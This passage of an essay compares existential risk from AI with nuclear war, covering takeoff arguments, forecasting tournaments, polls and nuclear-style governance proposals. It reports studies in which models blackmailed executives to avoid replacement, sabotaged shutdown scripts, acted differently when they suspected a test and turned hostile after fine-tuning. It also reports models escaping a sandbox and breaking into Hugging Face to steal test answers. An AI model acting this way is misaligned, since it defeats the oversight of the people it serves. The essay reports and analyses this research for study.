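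Existing chess programs play far better than any human but do not resist being switched off, because they only choose among legal moves on a board and have no representation of the switch. To resist, Omohundro's robot would have to understand the wider world, plan actions in it, and care about games well into the future. A machine that stops after finishing one task has much less to gain from survival.

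Limited goals are less safe than they look, though. Bostrom considered a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep checking its count to raise the probability that it counted correctly, using more and more resources. He noted that this happens only if the machine gives up nothing it values by checking. A designer could therefore give it a reason to stop, but would have to anticipate the problem.

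In a 2008 paper, Yudkowsky described the danger of a machine that gathers resources: "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

### Tests of trained models

When Bostrom and Omohundro wrote, no one could usefully test these ideas on existing systems. Researchers have since run many experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots, and three from 2025 bear directly on machine goals.

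In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. They asked it questions that had nothing to do with code. On a selected set, about 20 per cent of its answers were harmful or hostile, and some said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the team trained the model on the same flawed code but added requests explaining that it was for a security class. *Nature* published the work in January 2026. A small amount of training on one task changed the model's behaviour across many subjects without making it generally incompetent, as the orthogonality thesis would allow. The experiment did not show that the model had acquired a stable goal, since most of its answers to the selected questions were still acceptable.

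In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of sixteen models from several companies. In one, each model managed email for a fictional firm and learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. When nobody threatened to replace the models or gave them goals that conflicted with the firm's, they did not blackmail anyone. The results fit instrumental convergence, because the threat of replacement changed what the models did. But Anthropic had deliberately closed off most of the harmless options, so the percentages do not measure how often models would do this in ordinary use.

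Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would allow themselves to be shut down. The models solved simple mathematics problems and then received a warning that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. When researchers at Google DeepMind later stated explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, o3 complied every time. The model had conflicting instructions in Palisade's test, so its behaviour is poor evidence of a wish to survive. But Omohundro's argument does not require such a wish. His robot also prevents its own shutdown for the sake of its task, and one clear instruction was not always enough to stop o3 from doing the same.

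Good results are harder to interpret. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which a machine with bad goals behaves well while it is weak, because its makers would otherwise change it or turn it off. It acts on its real goals once nobody can stop it. Years of experience might teach people that more intelligent systems are safer, and they would discover the mistake only when it was too late to intervene. Anthropic found some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect a test. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in about 55 per cent of runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, compared with about 7 per cent of runs where it wrote that it was probably being tested.

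The treacherous turn also makes Bostrom's position hard to refute. If bad behaviour confirms the danger and good behaviour may be a disguise, no test of behaviour alone could count strongly against the position. Better evidence would have to come from examining a model's internal workings, or from training models to have known bad goals and seeing whether investigators can detect those goals.

### One project against the world

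A machine with bad goals could do only limited damage if everyone else could stop it. Bostrom therefore argued that the first superintelligence might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take control of the world. He looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union had both pursued, including the atomic bomb, satellites and long-range missiles. The slower country had been between one and sixty months behind. If a takeoff lasted only days or weeks, the leader would probably finish before anyone else began.

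Even a slower takeoff might have one winner. Suppose a project needs nine months to go from human level to the point where its AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach superintelligence. A rival that starts six months later will still be three months short of that point when the leader finishes. The leader is still only six months ahead, but its advantage in capability has grown enormously.

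Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about this in 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog to which both contributed. Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff, because a single AI could rewrite its software, or buy or steal time on other computers, without waiting for anyone to build a new factory. Hanson thought the whole economy would take off together. He argued that innovation consists mostly of small improvements, which firms copy or buy from one another. According to Yudkowsky's paper, Hanson had predicted that the world economy would double in between a month and a year, so they disagreed less about whether growth would be fast than about who would share in it.

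The core of the disagreement is how much faster one project can grow than the rest of the world. A project that started with 1/80,000 of the world's resources and doubled them every month would overtake everyone else combined in about sixteen months if the rest of the world stood still. If the rest of the world doubled its resources every two months, this would take almost three years. If both grew at the same rate, the project would never catch up, however fast that rate was.

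Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a guide for an online group reading Bostrom's book, includes a similar objection by Paul Christiano. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the world. Small groups with a new technology usually sell it, and it spreads. One member of the group replied that a machine would not need to outproduce everyone, since it could steal resources or attack weak points. Christiano thought a dominant company was more likely to have its own assets confiscated.

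Another member mentioned Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Others pointed out that the Spaniards had many local allies and brought diseases to which the defenders had no immunity. The allies do not necessarily weaken the comparison, because a machine might also win by helping one human faction against another.

Neither side in the 2008 debate has been clearly right so far. Several companies now have leading systems of similar ability, and new methods spread between them within months, much as Hanson expected. In the discussion guide, Grace quotes his remark that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw a choice of architecture "make a huge difference". The evidence has since gone against him. One general approach, training very large neural networks on huge amounts of data, has improved programming, translation and mathematics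 together, so intelligence could be improved in something like one place. Yudkowsky's main claim concerns what happens once machines do most of the research, so today's competition between companies does not settle it.

It is also unclear what a superintelligent machine could do with its lead. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to a commercial laboratory and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular machinery. Programs have predicted the shapes of most known proteins since the early 2020s, but nobody has yet used that knowledge to build Drexler's assemblers. A far more capable machine might still succeed, but predicting protein shapes, which sounded like one of the hardest steps, has left most of the work undone.

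### The nuclear monopoly and the Baruch Plan

Bostrom's main historical comparison was the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. The US could have tried to make its lead permanent by threatening to destroy any other country's nuclear programme, and attacking if the threat failed. Bertrand Russell, who later presented the manifesto against nuclear war, suggested giving the Soviet Union such an ultimatum, and John von Neumann favoured an attack.

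In 1946 the American government proposed a peaceful alternative, the Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations. An international agency would have controlled uranium and thorium mining and nuclear technology, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their veto on nuclear matters, so that none of them could block its own punishment. Stalin saw that the Soviet Union's opponents could easily outvote it and rejected the plan. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

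Bostrom considered why the United States had not taken over the world and doubted that the same reasons would restrain a machine. A nuclear war of conquest would have been horrific and expensive, whereas a superintelligence might disarm its rivals with little bloodshed or expense. Governments do not usually risk everything to gain more, because the second half of the world is worth less to them than the first. A machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible might take that risk. Unlike a single machine, human conspirators also have to worry about one another. If sixty people out of a hundred seize power, thirty-five of them may later throw out the other twenty-five.

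The comparison makes the American lead look more decisive than it was. The United States had about nine bombs in the middle of 1946 and about fifty in the middle of 1948. The Soviet Union had recently won a war despite losing much of its industry and an enormous number of people to a German invasion, so the destruction of a few cities might not have made it surrender.

The American lead also shrank, partly because Soviet spies had copied the design of the first bomb. Unlike an atomic bomb, Bostrom's machine would help design a better version of itself and so extend its lead. But if rivals could steal an AI system as easily as the Soviet Union stole the plutonium bomb's design, the American nuclear monopoly would count against his premise.

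The biggest difference is that the bomb had no goals. President Truman decided how to use the American monopoly, and other governments could reason with him, threaten him or wait for the next election. In the scenario Bostrom feared most, the machine itself holds the advantage. By then, an agreement between governments would be useless unless they could control the machine. A Baruch Plan for AI would therefore have to succeed before anyone built such a machine, when governments would disagree about whether the danger was real.

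Mistrust would be as serious a problem as it was in 1946. When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that their government would probably not try to prevent advanced AI, because a foreign power might then build it first. Bostrom described a 1986 meeting at which Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile defences with Mikhail Gorbachev. Gorbachev did not believe him, because the Americans were not even sharing their technology for milking cows.

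Verifying an agreement might be easier than Bostrom expected. He thought AI research needed only a personal computer, which would make secret projects hard to find. The leading systems now need data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and inspectors could find those more easily than a programmer at home. Inspectors would lose this advantage if better methods let people build dangerous systems with much less hardware.

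### Which premises carry the weight

Few participants in the debate now deny that human-level AI is possible. The orthogonality thesis is also fairly secure, but only because it is such a weak claim. Instrumental convergence is plausible for a machine that plans far ahead to achieve a lasting goal, but uncertain for systems that do one task at a time. These premises explain how a disaster could happen, but they do not make one likely.

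The argument depends mostly on the speed of improvement, on one machine's ability to outmatch the rest of the world, and on the unlisted premise that its builders will get its goals wrong. If each of these has a 90 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is 73 per cent; at 10 per cent each, it is 0.1 per cent. The evidence is too weak to show that either set of estimates is unreasonable.

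The speed of improvement matters most because it affects the other two. If improvement takes decades, rivals can catch up, and developers can study the failures of weaker systems before building stronger ones. If it takes weeks, the first machine may have no rivals, and its developers will have had little experience with similar systems. Thorstad's objections therefore threaten more of the argument than Kant's do.

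The danger remains, however, even if no single machine could outmatch everyone. In Moravec's forecast, people die out because they cannot compete with many robot companies, none of which has conquered the world. That kind of disaster would leave time to respond, and the claim that a first failure may be the last would no longer apply.

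## 2008 to 2026: how forecasters and the public rank the two threats

Vinge ranked nuclear war first in 2013 but gave no probabilities. In an informal survey in July 2008, people at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks had given their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) published the median, or middle, guess for each disaster in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*.

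The median participant saw a 30 per cent chance that nuclear wars would kill at least a million people, a 10 per cent chance that they would kill at least a billion, and a 1 per cent chance that they would kill everyone. For superintelligent AI the figures were 10, 5 and 5 per cent. The median participant therefore thought nuclear war was more likely to cause mass death but AI was more likely to cause extinction. The repeated 5 per cent suggests that participants expected an AI that killed a billion people to kill everyone.

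Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and did not say how many people replied. People who attend a conference on catastrophes probably also worry about them more than most people do.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. His estimate was one in ten for AI and one in a thousand for nuclear war, which makes AI a hundred times as likely to cause such a catastrophe. These estimates cover every kind of existential catastrophe, not only extinction.

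Ord meant his figures only as order-of-magnitude estimates, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it reasonable to treat them as partly guesswork. Ord's total is close to the 19 per cent estimate for extinction from all causes in the 2008 survey, but this is weak support for his figures because he worked at the same Oxford institute as Sandberg and Bostrom, who reported the survey.

### The tournament of 2022

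The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, made a much more careful attempt with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were experts on AI, nuclear weapons or other subjects, and 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about short-term political and economic questions. Participants worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and could win prizes for good arguments. The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant dates it rewarded participants who correctly predicted the others' answers.

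A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. Extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. The table gives the median answers. The answers on nuclear weapons come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and those on AI come from an article that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. The expert rows give nuclear experts' answers on nuclear weapons and AI experts' answers on AI.

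| Group and deadline | Nuclear catastrophe | AI catastrophe | Nuclear extinction | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2030 | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| Superforecasters, 2050 | 1.83% | 0.73% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Superforecasters, 2100 | 4% | 2.13% | 0.074% | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2030 | 1% | 0.35% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Experts, 2050 | 3.4% | 5% | 0.12% | 1.1% |
| Experts, 2100 | 8% | 12% | 0.55% | 3% |

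The ranking depends on the question and the deadline. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe more likely than an AI catastrophe at every date. They also thought nuclear extinction more likely than AI extinction by 2030, but put AI ahead for extinction by 2050 and 2100. The experts put AI ahead on both questions from 2050 onwards. Their forecasts are weaker evidence about the ranking because they come from separate groups, about thirty AI experts and thirteen nuclear experts, and people who study a danger for a living may rate it higher than others do. Among the superforecasters, 88 people answered on both threats.

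The superforecasters' median estimates made extinction by 2100 about five times as likely from AI as from nuclear war, and so did the experts'. The 2008 survey gives the same ratio, although the estimates for AI range from 0.38 to 5 per cent. Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agreed on the ratios between risks, but Ord's ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk is a hundred, far higher than five.

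### Survivors

The order changes because the forecasters expected nuclear war to leave survivors. The superforecasters' medians for 2100 suggest that about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with one in six AI catastrophes, though these figures are rough because medians do not divide exactly. Forecasters pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody would aim a missile at an isolated Pacific island. They disagreed about nuclear winter, and some suspected the people modelling it of campaigning for arms control.

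Sceptics of AI extinction made the same point about remote places, arguing that a machine would have little reason to spend effort killing people there. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that AI still ranked first because it could deliberately hunt down survivors. The categories also overlap, since forecasters listed nuclear weapons among the means an AI might use.

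The institute also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of a hundred new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share. But after the tournament, when superforecasters divided $50 billion as if nobody were yet spending anything on prevention, they gave nuclear risk the most. Hadshar's explanation is that they thought nuclear risk deserved more money in total, but AI risk was underfunded.

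### Four months of argument

The median expert put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

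The superforecasters and experts disagreed about what powerful AI would do as well as when it would arrive. In a follow-up survey, participants had to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent.

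Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, blamed the format. In an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he recalled that the teams spread their efforts over 59 questions and that he had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Commenters on the institute's announcement objected that about 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that gives existential risk high priority, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. About half the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who finished may have been unusually interested in such dangers.

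Individual estimates vary far more than the medians. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a 65 per cent chance that it would be possible by 2070 to build AI systems that can plan and seek power, 80 per cent that there would be strong incentives to use them, 40 per cent that making them safe would be much harder than making them attractive to use, and 65 per cent that some would then seek power in ways that did enormous damage. Multiplying these gives about 14 per cent. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5 per cent, and later raised it to above 10. David Thorstad put it at 0.00002 per cent, or one in five million. Alexander put the chance of AI extinction at 33 per cent before he read the tournament's results, and reading them led him to lower it only to between 20 and 25.

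### AI researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a much larger group in 2023 and published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Of the 2,778 researchers surveyed, 1,321 gave a probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5 per cent, and the mean was 16.2 per cent because some people gave very high figures. Across four versions of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. The 5 per cent median is not directly comparable with the tournament's 3 per cent, because this question had no deadline and included outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered.

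Others have since put much the same question to different groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5 per cent from a Harvard audience before the speakers began. The audience had chosen to come, and the organisers had altered the wording slightly. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models and found a median of 10 per cent, with nine-tenths of the answers between 3.5 and 15.8. The models' answers varied far less than people's do, but the models were trained on much of the same writing, so 241 answers may carry little more information than a handful.

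AI experts do not necessarily know the arguments about AI's dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. This may be because the arguments convince people who study them, or because only people who are already worried study them.

### What the public thinks

In surveys about the likely causes of human extinction, far more people choose nuclear war than AI. In September 2025, YouGov asked 1,101 American adults to pick up to three causes from a list. *The Rapture poll results* (2025) reports that 51 per cent chose nuclear war, 14 per cent a religious apocalypse and 12 per cent robots or AI. When British adults were asked to name causes without a list for Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), 42 per cent named nuclear weapons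 or other weapons of mass destruction and 9 per cent named AI.

Concern about AI looks much greater when people consider it alone. YouGov's *AI poll results* (2026) found in the spring that 45 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. By the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Some of the increase may be real, but the wording also differed, and a "potential threat" is easier to worry about than the end of the human race. Because both figures are about AI alone, they don't show whether people now fear it as much as nuclear war.

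Expecting a catastrophe is also different from being concerned about it. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent listed AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Voters might think that extinction is far off or that politicians cannot prevent it, or they might not take their own answers very seriously.

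The answers also change with events and politics. YouGov found that the share of Britons who named nuclear war as a likely cause of human extinction rose from 43 to 61 per cent after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, while the figures for other causes hardly changed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals worried about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45 per cent.

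### How the forecasts have fared

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both superforecasters and experts had badly underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent. Across that question and three others about standard tests of language models, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

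The experts did better on some questions and the superforecasters on others, and over all 38 the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than if they had predicted that nothing would change. Participants who had been accurate about the near future did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk, so the results do not show which group was nearer the truth about extinction.

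The institute went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their original views. It is therefore unclear whether the forecasters would change their estimates much now. More outcomes will be known in 2030, including whether Bostrom has declared that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

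### What such numbers can show

Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, or how often something has happened before. Human extinction has never happened, and nobody would be alive to record it if it had. The historical record is of little help even for nuclear catastrophe. Some forecasters used the "rule of three", which divides three by the number of years without an event to find the highest annual risk that fits the record reasonably well. Seventy-seven years without a nuclear catastrophe gives an upper limit of about 3.9 per cent a year, which would mean a 95 per cent chance by 2100, but the record also fits a risk close to zero.

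The wording of a question can affect people's estimates more than evidence does. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5 per cent. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very rare events, the median was one in 30 million. Nobody has tested whether wording would sway experts as easily.

Waiting will not settle the disagreement either. Suppose someone in 2022 thought the experts' 3 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent were equally likely to be the true risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. If humanity survives to 2100, that person should lower their confidence in the experts' figure only from 50 to 49.3 per cent.

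These are good reasons not to treat any single figure as a measurement. But governments have to divide money and attention between the threats anyway, and a minister who refuses to estimate the risks still acts on some view of them. Numerical estimates at least let others criticize that view. They also showed that the tournament's two groups disagreed mainly about what advanced AI would do, which would have been hard to tell from words like "unlikely".

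Even the low estimates imply a serious danger. With eight billion people alive, the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent chance of AI extinction amounts to an average of about 30 million deaths. Adding catastrophes short of extinction, and assuming each kills a tenth of humanity, brings the average to about 44 million deaths from AI and 37 million from nuclear weapons. If each killed two billion instead, the averages would be about 65 million for AI and 84 million for nuclear weapons, putting nuclear war first. Anyone who agrees with Parfit about the loss of future generations would still put AI first. For someone who counts only the living, the ranking depends partly on how many people would starve after a nuclear war, which scientists can at least study.

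## 2012 to 2026: warnings about AI borrow from nuclear politics

In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Two years later Tallinn joined the physicist Max Tegmark and others in founding the US-based Future of Life Institute, which campaigns and funds research. Both organisations worked on AI alongside older dangers such as nuclear war.

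Most people first heard of the danger from celebrities. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three colleagues wrote in the *Independent* that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. In August Elon Musk, who had been reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Neither man was an AI researcher or added to the argument. Good had already argued that such a machine would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, which was the reason Hawking gave.

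In January 2015 Hawking, Musk and many leading AI researchers signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for research on how to make AI reliable and beneficial. The letter was much milder than the headlines and did not mention extinction. Musk gave the institute ten million dollars for such research. By the end of the year he had also helped found OpenAI, partly because he feared what Google might do if it built advanced AI first.

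### From one sentence to a call for prohibition

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. None of the leading laboratories did. In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such ...". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

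The organisers wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such fears, and to show them how many others shared them. A short text suited that purpose because people who disagreed on other questions could still sign it. But it gave no argument, probability or policy. The word "alongside" meant only that governments should take both AI and nuclear war seriously, not that AI was as likely to kill people.

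The next large campaign came in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, his wife Meghan and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, among the first to sign. The Future of Life Institute has since counted 134,015 signatures.

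The prohibition reverses the burden of proof, since developers would have to show that superintelligence was safe before building it. Schell had made much the same argument about nuclear war. But a government trying to enforce the prohibition would have to decide which projects it covered, and Vinge had warned that researchers might create superintelligence while they thought they were making small adjustments.

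### The builders ask for brakes

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. This resembles the behaviour of Omohundro's chess robot, which takes over other computers because that helps it to win. The intrusion fell far short of a takeover, and Hugging Face detected and contained it by itself.

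In late July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan reports that, according to experts, a company acting alone would lose ground to less careful rivals, so the companies want an outsider to hold them all to the same rules.

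Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the petition, so it was not a revolt by staff. OpenAI helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The warnings then became more urgent. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, long known for predicting a slow takeoff, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Two days after that report appeared, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down.

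The atomic scientists who campaigned after 1945 had already built the bomb, and governments owned it. Many of the people who signed in 2026 were still building the technology they warned about, and some of them ran the companies. Their warning carries weight because they know the systems and a slowdown could cost them money, but they may also benefit from rules that smaller competitors would struggle to follow.

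Governments responded with declarations. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September, was signed by 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. It called for compulsory testing before release and asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and make verification possible. The next day, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. In November, six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised a common framework for testing advanced models. Their *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) names loss of control as one of the risks to be managed. Neither the United States nor China signed either declaration.

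### AI and the Doomsday Clock

In 2007 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* began to consider climate change when setting its Clock, and it added AI over the next decade or so. In January 2024, at the first setting after the one-sentence statement, the *Bulletin* noted, without taking a side, that some respected experts feared AI might threaten humanity's existence and that others thought such talk was a distraction.

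On 27 January 2026 the hands of the Doomsday Clock moved four seconds, to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest they have ever been. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) lists expiring nuclear treaties, climate change, AI and disinformation among the reasons. In its detailed discussion of technology, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) covers AI in nuclear command, AI that might help design new pathogens, and AI that spreads falsehoods and so makes every other threat harder to deal with. It does not mention superintelligence.

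The Clock is poor evidence for the singularity thesis, though campaigners may be tempted to cite it, because its keepers treated AI mainly as something that makes older dangers worse. Their tone may be changing. At a press conference in July, their chairman, the astrophysicist Daniel Holz, called AI "a technology we do not understand" and said it was developing faster than humans could comprehend.

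### Inspectors for AI

Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that by 2026 the nuclear comparison had prevailed over dozens of others. People used it to support opposite policies. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI first, while others wanted an AI version of the later nuclear treaties.

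The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the most popular model. OpenAI's leaders proposed something like it for superintelligence in May 2023. In the preface to *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), Rees asked how much sovereignty nations would have to yield to new bodies of this kind. Under the IAEA's safeguards, a country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors weigh it, take samples, and install cameras and seals. They compare their measurements with the country's records to notice quickly if enough material for a bomb has gone missing. For plutonium, the agency sets that amount at eight kilograms. In an AI version, companies might declare their data centres and largest training runs, and inspectors would check computer logs and test the finished models for dangerous abilities.

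The International Atomic Energy Agency's record is mixed. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. North Korea expelled inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. But inspectors confirmed that South Africa had dismantled its weapons, and far fewer countries have the bomb than Kennedy feared.

An AI agency would have a harder job. Nobody can measure how dangerous a model is, and copies of it can cross borders electronically. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy considers such an agency unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026).

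Another problem is that the IAEA mostly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept the same inspections. If an AI agency copied this arrangement, it would inspect every country except the United States and China, where companies build the most advanced systems.

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) thinks writers on AI often confuse these safeguards with arms control, in which rival states check each other's compliance with an agreement. An American–Chinese deal to slow AI would be arms control, so each side would have to agree on what the other could see. Panda argues that political obstacles have hindered nuclear verification more than technical ones, and expects the same with AI.

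The test-ban negotiations show how such talks can fail over a detail. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the difference between Washington and Moscow came down to the number of yearly inspections on Soviet soil. The Americans wanted seven, to check whether suspicious tremors were earthquakes or underground tests, and the Soviets offered three. They never agreed on a number. That August they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, and went on testing underground. A first AI treaty might similarly cover only what satellites and electricity meters can detect, such as the largest data centres.

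### Chips as uranium

Some proposals target the hardware instead. Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, so a group of supplier countries has restricted exports of nuclear material and equipment since the 1970s. Advanced AI chips are similarly scarce. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the smallest circuits, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, produces most of the leading chips. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022.

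A fuller system would list every advanced chip in a register. Owners would report sales, and anyone assembling more than a set number of chips would need a licence. The time a chip's signals took to reach known computers might confirm its location. Inspectors could then look for missing chips as nuclear inspectors now look for missing plutonium.

The comparison helps in finding large projects but is a poor guide to how large is too large. Physics roughly fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs. Designers have learned to use less since 1945, but not a hundred times less. The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls every year as methods improve. If it halves each year, a limit that just prevents a dangerous system today will be eight times too high in three years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and it would eventually cover computers that universities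 and ordinary businesses own.

Chips are also easier to hide than an enrichment plant, and American prosecutors have charged several people with smuggling them to China. Controls on chips do little once somebody has published a trained model. Gibbons cites a recent *Foreign Affairs* essay, which argues that the nuclear world has no equivalent to the public release of a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve.

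These are reasons to doubt that chip limits could work for ever. The limits could still delay the largest projects while methods caught up, and a delay is valuable if people use it to make the systems safer.

### Deterrence by sabotage

If the leading powers will not accept limits, they might threaten each other's projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of a company that supplied data to AI developers.

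The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises their reasoning. A state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it and be able to undermine its rivals' security, or lose control and put everyone in danger. Either way, rivals have a reason to sabotage the project, perhaps by a cyberattack. If each state knows this, the threat of sabotage alone might stop it from trying to build superintelligence. The scheme avoids one difficulty with deterring a runaway machine, because the threat is directed at people before the machine exists.

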